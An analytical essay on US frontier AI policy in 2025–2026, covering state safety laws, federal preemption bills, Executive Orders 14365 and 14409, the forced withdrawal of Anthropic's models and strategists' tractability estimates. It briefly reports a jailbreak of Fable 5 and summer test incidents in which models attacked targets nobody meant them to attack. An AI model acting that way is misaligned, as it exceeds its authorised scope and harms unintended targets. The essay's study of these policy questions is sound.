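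Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and by July Bullock counted it among existing state laws. It brings back the outside audits that California had dropped. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that SB 315, unlike later federal proposals, has no system for licensing auditors. This worries Bullock because companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome.

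CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that, among the state bills it compared, the strictest failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. This gives strategists more hope of passing laws than of changing what companies do. Most large developers had already promised at Seoul to publish safety plans, so these laws mainly make it harder for them to stop publishing them.

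Colorado's AI Act of 2024 addresses discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite voicing misgivings, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. It became the main target of federal efforts to override state AI laws.

### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models or automated decisions for ten years. It offered no federal safety rules in their place. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans opposed the provision, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Senators tried a five-year compromise, but it failed, and on 1 July they voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

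The vote makes the opposition look larger than it was, since even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate, voted for removal once he had clearly lost. The fight before the vote is better evidence, because it showed that enough Republicans cared about state powers or child safety to block a measure that their leaders and much of the industry wanted.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They gave up in early December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, as saying that "both sides are kind of dug in". By then the two camps were in a $150 million lobbying fight.

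Trump signed Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. As the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows, it relies on several kinds of indirect pressure:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to certain federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
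- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption statute for Congress.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI from the proposed statute, but not laws on catastrophic risk. Colorado's is the only state law it names, but the Commerce list also had to include laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law.

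Much of this pressure depended on the Commerce list. The broadband penalty applies to states whose laws are on the list, and the communications regulator's 90-day period starts only when Commerce publishes it. Commerce was due to publish the list by 11 March 2026 but had still not done so in late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

On 1 July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". This too came late, because Colorado had already replaced its law. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, and a policy statement is in any case only the agency's opinion, which a court can reject.

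### What the courts have decided

By late November 2026, no court had ruled on whether federal law preempts a state AI law. The nearest thing to a test was a suit xAI filed in Colorado that spring. The federal government joined the suit on 24 April, the first time it had taken part in a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

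Three days later a magistrate judge paused enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's own attorney general jointly requested the pause, so it does not show that the judge thought the law invalid. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law focused on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

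The lawsuit may have led Colorado to act sooner, but state politicians had been trying to soften the law since before the order existed. The case would also have had little bearing on SB 53. In its press release, the Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended racial or sexual disparities while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. SB 53 is a frontier transparency law and has neither provision.

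The legal arguments that could be used against SB 53 look weaker. Order 14365 tells the task force to argue that state laws burden interstate commerce. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere. The task force can also argue that existing federal regulations preempt state laws. The administration weakened this argument by revoking Order 14110, because there are now hardly any federal rules on frontier models for a state law to conflict with.

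### The federal bills of 2026

Only Congress could settle the matter, and in 2026 two of its members offered the states' supporters something in return for preemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks. They released their 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June.

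The draft would have given large developers duties much like those in SB 53 and required an audit every six months by a federally licensed "independent verification organization". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the draft would also have made CAISI permanent and given it $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its 2026 budget. In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

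It was unclear exactly which state laws the draft would override. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws and displace a California law on publishing summaries of training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived. But the Future of Privacy Forum noted that a chatbot law might also require changes to training, which would make it hard to separate regulation of development from regulation of use. Bullock found that no existing preemption statute uses the draft's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have had no precedent to follow.

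Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He would have accepted federal rules on transparency, audits and incidents that replaced only state rules on those same subjects. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

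Obernolte and Trahan's next version came close to Bullock's exchange. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in only three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits of that risk, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. California's training-data law would therefore probably survive. So would bills like Steve Padilla's SB 867, introduced in January 2026, which proposed a four-year ban on selling children toys that contain AI chatbots.

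Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the word "new" is ambiguous. A company could argue that it covers any state duty not found in the federal act, while a state could argue that it spares laws passed earlier. The FRONTIER Act is also permanent, whereas the June draft lapsed after three years, so the FRONTIER Act is harsher on laws about catastrophic risk even though it is the narrower bill.

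The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A suspension could last up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Neither Order 14110 nor any of the three state laws contains such a power. The Act would also bar officials from using any other federal power to stop a model on those grounds. If they cited imminent catastrophe, they could not use export controls, as Commerce had to in June 2026 to get two of Anthropic's models withdrawn.

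The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. In November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a revised outline with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override only state laws that are less protective. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

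### One company under four sets of rules

Suppose a California company has $2 billion in yearly revenue, has spent $4 billion on AI over three years and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Thieves copy the model's weights, but nobody has been hurt yet. The table excludes New York and Illinois and assumes that all federal duties are in effect. Its last row combines the November floor with the duties in the July bill.

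| Rules in force | Duty to report the theft | Outside audit | A stricter California law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, no federal law | None until someone is injured | None | Applies |
| June draft | To CAISI within 15 days | Every six months | Blocked for three years |
| July FRONTIER Act | To Commerce within 72 hours | Every year | Blocked permanently |
| Federal floor | To Commerce within 72 hours | Every year | Applies |

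SB 53 is weakest on the theft because it counts stolen weights as an incident only if the theft results in death or injury. The federal drafts dropped that condition. The sponsors of the July bill also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post on the bill. If Congress had passed a moratorium on state laws with no federal rules to replace them, like the one proposed in 2025, the company would have had no duties.

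The July bill has a flaw that is easy to miss if every duty is assumed to have begun. Large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans, but the ban on state rules has no delayed start. On a plain reading, California would have to stop enforcing SB 53's version of this duty immediately, leaving developers with no enforceable duty to publish until the federal one began.

The July bill and SB 53 also cover different companies. The July bill requires a safety plan only from developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that has spent $800 million on AI in that time must publish a plan under SB 53, but the July bill wouldn't require one and would stop California from requiring it. The bill would, however, cover a start-up that spends billions and earns only $60 million, which SB 53 mostly exempts. A federal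 floor would close both gaps, because each company would have to follow whichever law is stricter for it.

### One national rule or a state backstop

Supporters of a single national rule usually argue first that complying with many state rules is costly. Order 14365 warns of "50 different regulatory regimes" that are hardest on start-ups. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, made a similar complaint about a "fifty-state patchwork" in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The complaint is reasonable for AI law in general, where states have passed many unrelated rules on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes, but much weaker for frontier safety laws. Only three states have them, their transparency sections are nearly identical, and most of the duties don't apply to start-ups.

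Bullock makes a better argument, about capacity. If AI becomes dangerous enough to need serious regulation, the federal government will almost certainly have to provide it, and an agency can't acquire the necessary expertise in a few months. Illinois can require an audit, but it can't easily run a licensing system for auditors of Californian software companies. The federal government also has the classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test frontier models well. These are reasons to pass a federal law, but one that set minimum standards and let states exceed them would build the same expertise as one that barred stricter state rules.

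Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the June draft, arguing that states have been a "backstop" while Congress stalled. The record so far supports him. Three states have passed frontier safety laws since 2023, while Congress has passed none. States can also correct a weak rule sooner, as Illinois did when it modeled its law on California's and added audits. One objection is that a large state's rule governs the whole country in practice, although voters elsewhere had no say in it. This is a fair objection to state law on a national security problem, but it would be stronger if Congress had offered those voters a federal law.

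A ceiling also makes AI regulation depend on one enforcer. Commerce used a press release to stop enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, and Bullock doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make frontier safety a priority. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general sue companies that break the federal rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. The attorneys general could then enforce the law if Commerce did not, but under a ceiling they could do little if the federal requirements turned out to be too weak.

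With a federal floor, someone has to decide whether a state's law is more protective than the federal one, which may be unclear if, say, the state requires more frequent audits by less qualified auditors. Companies would also lose most of the benefit of a federal law, since they would still face stricter rules in some states. Trump, who wants a "minimally burdensome" standard, would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

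So a strategist may have to choose between a better bill and one more likely to pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that existing state laws reduce risk by one point and a new federal law would reduce it by three. A ceiling that replaces the state laws then gains two points, and a floor that keeps them gains three, so the floor is the better choice only if it has more than two thirds of the ceiling's chance of passing. If there is also a one-in-three chance that Commerce neglects the federal law completely, the expected gain falls to one point for the ceiling and two for the floor, and the floor needs only more than half the ceiling's chance. The more a strategist distrusts future enforcement, the stronger the case for holding out for a floor, or at least for a ceiling that expires.

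## Events that force attention: US policy in 2026

The Trump administration spent most of 2025 removing federal requirements on AI developers. In June 2026 it asked developers for early access to their most capable models and, ten days later, forced Anthropic to take two models off the market. The policy changed because officials noticed that AI models had become very good at hacking, not because of an election or a new statute.

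### Focusing events and warning shots

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Kingdon coined the term and placed such events in the problem stream, but he defined them loosely. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition that Thomas Birkland, one of its co-authors, proposed in 1997. The event must be sudden and fairly rare, it must harm a particular place or community or reveal that it could, and the public must learn of it at about the same time as policymakers. Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand which ones will hold attention. Even events that get attention may not change policy. School shootings, for example, reach the top of the American agenda but don't often lead to new policy.

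AI risk strategists more often talk about warning shots, which draw attention and also provide evidence of a larger danger to come. Some events do only one of these. A dramatic resignation may get wide attention but reveal little about the models, while a laboratory result may be strong evidence that few people outside the field hear about. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because what one person sees as a warning, another may see as a minor bug.

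Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, sets three conditions for a warning shot to change someone's mind:

- The person already knows that this kind of event would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
- The person can recognise the event quickly for what it is.
- The event points to an appropriate next step.

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, wrote the post to argue against colleagues who were waiting for a disaster to persuade people. In one imagined case, an AI system kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update, and most people have moved on by the time investigators find the cause. A commenter replied that anyone who expects sudden opportunities should prepare differently, for example by keeping finished proposals in reserve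 and saving credibility for the right moment. Elmore agreed, but thought this also depended on slow persuasion beforehand.

Others doubt that any warning would be enough. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a clear AI disaster will almost necessarily come from a system much weaker than one that could kill everyone, so it probably won't implicate superintelligence. A LessWrong post, *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development, and nothing in 2026 met that standard.

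### Mythos Preview and the June order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company restricted access because the model could find previously unknown software flaws and work out how to exploit them.

Mythos only partly fits Birkland's definition. The announcement was sudden and revealed a possible harm, but software flaws threaten nearly everyone, not one community, and nobody had yet been hurt. Mythos meets Elmore's conditions better, at least for security officials. They already considered unknown software flaws dangerous, could check whether an attack worked, and knew they next had to get such models early and patch their systems. None of this required a view on whether AI might escape human control, which probably explains why the administration's response dealt only with hacking.

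The White House planned to sign an executive order on 21 May and had invited the heads of AI companies to the ceremony. Trump called it off hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). This was the same race argument that politicians had made after DeepSeek's R1, and it delayed the order by twelve days.

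Trump signed Order 14409 in private on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) called the abandoned draft "nearly identical". *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences. The signed order gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, down from up to 90 in the draft (some in the industry had wanted 14), and adds the Commerce Secretary to the consultations. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

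The order's text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the process for new models:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model passes the threshold and is therefore a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
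4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model next and can use it to secure critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to these partners, not to the public. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners' early access lasts, so a model could stay with the government and a few companies indefinitely. The order allows this, but the developer would have to agree, and most developers need paying customers.

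The rest of the order is about defence. It directs agencies to strengthen federal systems, help rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, and set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

### How the order differs from the 2023 reporting duty

The June order and Biden's reporting duty were both meant to give the government early notice of powerful models, but they differ in almost every other way.

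| | Reporting duty, October 2023 | Order 14409, June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Learn about training plans, security and test results | Examine models before release and give defenders a head start |
| Legal force | Mandatory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary; cites no specific statute |
| Agency in charge | Commerce Department | The NSA designates models; Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security lead the design of the framework |
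| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, evading human control | Hacking |
| Models covered | Mainly those above 10^26 operations | Those above a classified capability threshold |
| What the government gets | Reports | Up to 30 days with the model |

Officials can learn more from a month with a model than from a company's report about it. A capability threshold also stays useful longer than a compute threshold. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the framework covers it, and outsiders can't judge a classified threshold. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework.

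Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden observe in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order is closer to the promises Biden obtained from companies in July 2023. They add that a company that stays out faces no penalty but may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. CAISI had already tested unreleased models under Trump, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. The order's main change was to give an intelligence agency the deciding role in work that a standards agency had been doing.

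Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*. The administration never published it. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it, so the public can't tell which developers take part or what the government does with their models.

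### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It was a limited version of the more capable Mythos 5, which few customers could use, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*.

On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so blocking access from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

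Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays an official's account, first given to Axios, that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The trigger was apparently a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, which officials believed could give anyone access to Fable's hacking abilities. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its defences.

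Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restriction in a letter dated 30 June, 18 days after imposing it (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce".

OpenAI avoided a confrontation. According to Lawfare's October 2026 article on the new system, the company initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to.

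### Is this licensing in practice?

Transformer concluded within days that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Officials had asked Anthropic to hold back, and when it refused, they used a law that left it no practical way to keep selling. Other developers now know that the same could happen to them, so they have good reason to ask permission first, or to comply with officials' requests. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 fits this account, and Lawfare also described the result as a de facto licensing system.

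The administration rejects the description. Order 14409 states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security adds that Trump could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new law from Congress. The denial is correct about the order itself, but the disclaimer covers only that section, and another section leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those powers to do much of what the order said it did not authorise.

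Trump came close to conceding the point in September, when he wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" This is probably better described as personal discretion than as licensing. A licensing body normally decides before a product goes on sale, using criteria published in advance. Anthropic received its order after Fable's release, and nobody had published a threshold for the company to meet.

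Transformer made a similar complaint, though it wrote that a licensing regime might well be necessary. It also said it was unclear whether officials feared the model or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over military uses of Claude, so it is reasonable to suspect the second motive, but the quick restoration of both models is some evidence against it.

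One forced withdrawal and one voluntary delay are weak evidence for a whole regime. But a threat can work without being carried out, and because the framework is secret, outsiders can't see the cases that would settle the question. Just Security suspects that leading companies may like such a system because they have access to the White House and smaller rivals don't, though Anthropic's experience shows that even a leading company can lose that access.

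The government now has part of the power that strategists wanted to give it through licensing in 2023, but without the procedure that licensing would have included. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but objected to how officials had done it. A better procedure would need a test of whether a model with a known jailbreak is dangerous enough to recall, and technical researchers would need to devise that test.

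### September 2026

Mythos had shown what people could do with a capable model. During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed test break-ins in which models attacked targets nobody had meant them to attack. These incidents were much better evidence about loss of control than Mythos was.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who were staying at Anthropic agreed in public, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them,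 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's reply is arguably the better evidence, since he knew the research well and had good reasons to keep quiet.

The next day, OpenAI published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). In it, Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do and urged Congress to pass them before it adjourned. Lehane also wanted companies to notify any organisation whose systems their models had broken into. Only sixteen months earlier, Sam Altman had testified against mandatory approval before release.

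OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, on subjects such as independent safety assessments and gene-synthesis screening. It had previously declined to endorse some of them, and attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities. These endorsements are a better sign that its position had changed than its request for a federal law, because Governor Newsom could sign the bills within weeks. The federal request carried little risk, since Congress was due to leave in a few weeks.

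In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with the majority leader, John Thune. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

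The talks failed in less than three weeks. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By the next day, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had voiced concerns (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak.

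On 14 September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". The next day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies "can self-police" and that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch that day. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut" by 16 September.

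On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz and Klobuchar both said the talks were at a standstill. The same day, Trump and company leaders signed their voluntary accord at the White House. According to the text quoted by Rugaber and colleagues, "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

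### Why attention produced no statute

Each event affected Kingdon's three streams differently.

| Event | Problem | Policy | Politics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, April | AI hacking becomes a security problem | Early access to models gains support | Lori Trahan joins Republican Jay Obernolte on a federal bill |
| June order | Little change | The government has a process for early access | Trump accepts a voluntary role for the government |
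| June withdrawal | Jailbreaks become a government concern | Export controls become a way to stop a release | Developers learn the cost of refusing a request |
| Disclosed break-ins, summer | Loss of control has concrete examples | Demands grow for monitoring and incident reports | Hawley and Blumenthal press for a vote on their bill |
| Coxon's resignation, September | Warnings reach a mass audience | Little change | More members of Congress look for bipartisan bills; Trump and Johnson dismiss the alarm |
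| OpenAI's statement, September | Little change | Mandatory rules gain a major company's support | Industry opposition weakens |
| Midterms, November | Little change | Little change | Democrats win both chambers |

By mid-September the problem stream was stronger than in 2023, and the policy stream held finished bills instead of one bold idea. The politics stream favoured executive action but not legislation. The June order needed only one person's consent, and even that was in doubt for twelve days. A statute needed Johnson to give it time on the House floor, 60 votes in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) noted that the parties still cooperate in crises and cited the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun laws of 2021 and 2022, but President Biden had wanted all of those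 laws.

There were also too many proposals. Besides the Cruz–Klobuchar draft and the Obernolte–Trahan bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted a mandatory "kill switch" and a government power to order shutdowns. Senator John Kennedy proposed a kill switch that only companies would control. DeLeo and colleagues describe how attention to a contested issue leads advocates to flood the debate with their own versions of the problem and its solution. In Elmore's terms, the break-ins met the third condition badly because, unlike Mythos, they pointed to no obvious next step.

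Executive action may have reduced the pressure for a law. Hawley said he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "firm it up". A senator less interested in the subject could reasonably conclude that informal testing was enough.

It is too early to conclude that the attention was wasted. DeLeo and colleagues cite the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act about 17 months later, in August 1990. The same interval, counted from the break-ins that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, would end in December 2027. The research they review finds that single events rarely create an opportunity for policy change, but repeated experience of a problem can, and several AI events occurred within six months in 2026. But the AI incidents, unlike the oil spill, did no damage that anyone could see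 on television.

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, which changes who will write the next bills. Lieu had already suggested to party leaders that they create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee, which makes a bill with weak standards and broad preemption less likely.

Public opinion favours AI safeguards, though how much this will help is unclear. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. It is easy to agree with a pollster, and the figure doesn't measure how high AI ranks among the issues people think about unprompted. Senator Bernie Sanders said AI had been a major campaign issue all over the country, but he wants to pause its development,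 which gives him a reason to see it that way.

A strict bill is now much more likely to reach a vote, but only slightly more likely to become law unless Trump changes his mind, as he did on the June order in less than two weeks. He can still veto any bill until January 2029, and Democrats are far from having two thirds of either chamber.

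## How strategists revised their estimates of tractability

Strategists who extrapolated from a single year would have misjudged how tractable US policy was. Giving up in the summer of 2025 would have meant missing the June 2026 order, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the Senate talks that autumn, while staying because 2023 had gone well would have meant achieving very little in Washington for most of 2025. From late 2024 several people published more careful estimates, and some of their predictions can now be checked.

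### Passing, lasting and working

The value of an extra campaigner depends on how much that person's effort raises a measure's chance of passing. A bill that is 90 percent likely to pass anyway is a poor use of a new campaigner, however good the bill is. So governance tractability can be written as

$$\text{expected risk reduction} = \Delta p \times s \times w$$

where Δp is the rise in the chance of passing that the added effort causes, s is the chance that the measure lasts, and w is how far it cuts the risk of catastrophe if it does, in percentage points.

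The numbers below are invented. They describe what ten extra people might achieve in a year of work on a federal law for testing frontier models.

| Year | Added chance of passing | Chance of lasting | Risk cut if it lasts | Expected reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 4% | 40% | 1 point | 0.016 points |
| 2025 | 0.5% | 40% | 1 point | 0.002 points |
| 2026 | 2% | 60% | 1.5 points | 0.018 points |

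Only the first factor falls in 2025, because a hostile president makes the law harder to pass without changing what it would do. The 2026 row is based on the assumptions that a law would need votes from both parties, and would therefore last longer, and that evaluators had built better tests by then. The 2026 total is slightly above the 2023 total, even though the ten people raise the law's chances of passing by half as much. A strategist who also halved the other two factors in 2025 would have estimated 0.0005 points, a quarter of the correct figure.

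Now suppose the same ten people could cut the risk by 0.01 points a year through technical alignment research. Over the three years, staying in policy would cut it by 0.036 points and staying in research by 0.030. Moving to research for 2025 and then back to policy would cut it by 0.044 if they lost no output by moving. But if they lost half a year's output with each move, the total would drop to 0.030, and they would do better to stay in policy through the bad year.

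A single bad year could mean that a policy window has closed for now or that the long-run rate of success is low. If the window has closed, extra effort achieves little now but more later, so people should stay and prepare. If the long-run rate is low, good years are too rare to be worth waiting for.

### Many failures from one shock

Most of the American failures in 2025 followed from one election, so they were weaker evidence about tractability than their number suggested.

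Suppose a strategist gives equal odds to a hopeful view, that policy windows open in five years out of ten, and a gloomy view, that they open in only one. A year without a window has a 50 percent chance on the hopeful view and a 90 percent chance on the gloomy one, so one such year should lower confidence in the hopeful view from 50 to about 36 percent. If the strategist counts six failed measures as six separate years without a window, confidence falls to about 3 percent.

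Statisticians have a rough formula for this. If *n* outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information about the average as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten measures are worth about 1.2. The 0.8 is a guess, but for measures that a single administration decided, the true figure was probably high.

Other countries provide some independent evidence. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, pointed out that the G7's statement on AI and prosperity that summer did not contain the word "safety", and saw this as part of a broader shift. Some of that shift, such as France's choice of theme for the Paris summit, began before Trump's election. But these governments were watching one another and worrying about the same competitors, so the foreign cases might add only one or two independent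 observations.

The correction also applies to good news. The June order and Lori Trahan's decision to work with Jay Obernolte both followed from Mythos, so they are closer to one success than two.

### Leicht's case in December 2024

Leicht wrote after the veto of SB 1047 and the presidential election, but before Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Leicht doubted that two years of advocacy had made a comprehensive safety law much more likely by 2028, and thought people had attempted more than the political opportunity allowed. Some premises of this argument have held up better than others.

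Advocates use up credibility when they warn about future capabilities. To justify strict rules, they had to describe vivid dangers, and their careful hedges got lost in short meetings. Leicht's example is AI-assisted pathogens. Some officials came away thinking the danger was more urgent than it was, and when evidence suggested that current models posed limited biological risk, the advocates who had relied on that danger lost credibility. The damage was limited, at least in Washington. Less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump signed an order about AI hacking. Security officials could test that danger themselves, so they didn't need to trust anyone's forecast.

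Leicht also argued that rules against future harms burden companies with paperwork at once, while nobody notices the benefit of avoiding a disaster. This argument has held up well, since the state laws that passed in 2025 required little of developers beyond what they had already promised.

Leicht's prediction that the opponents of SB 1047 would organise faster the next time was only half right. They raised a great deal of money, but California passed SB 53 a year later without a comparable fight. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047 and later drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, supported SB 53 and told 80,000 Hours that it hadn't been "a lightning rod of controversy". Opposition seems to depend heavily on what a bill demands. SB 1047's defeat may even have helped SB 53 pass by showing Scott Wiener what to leave out.

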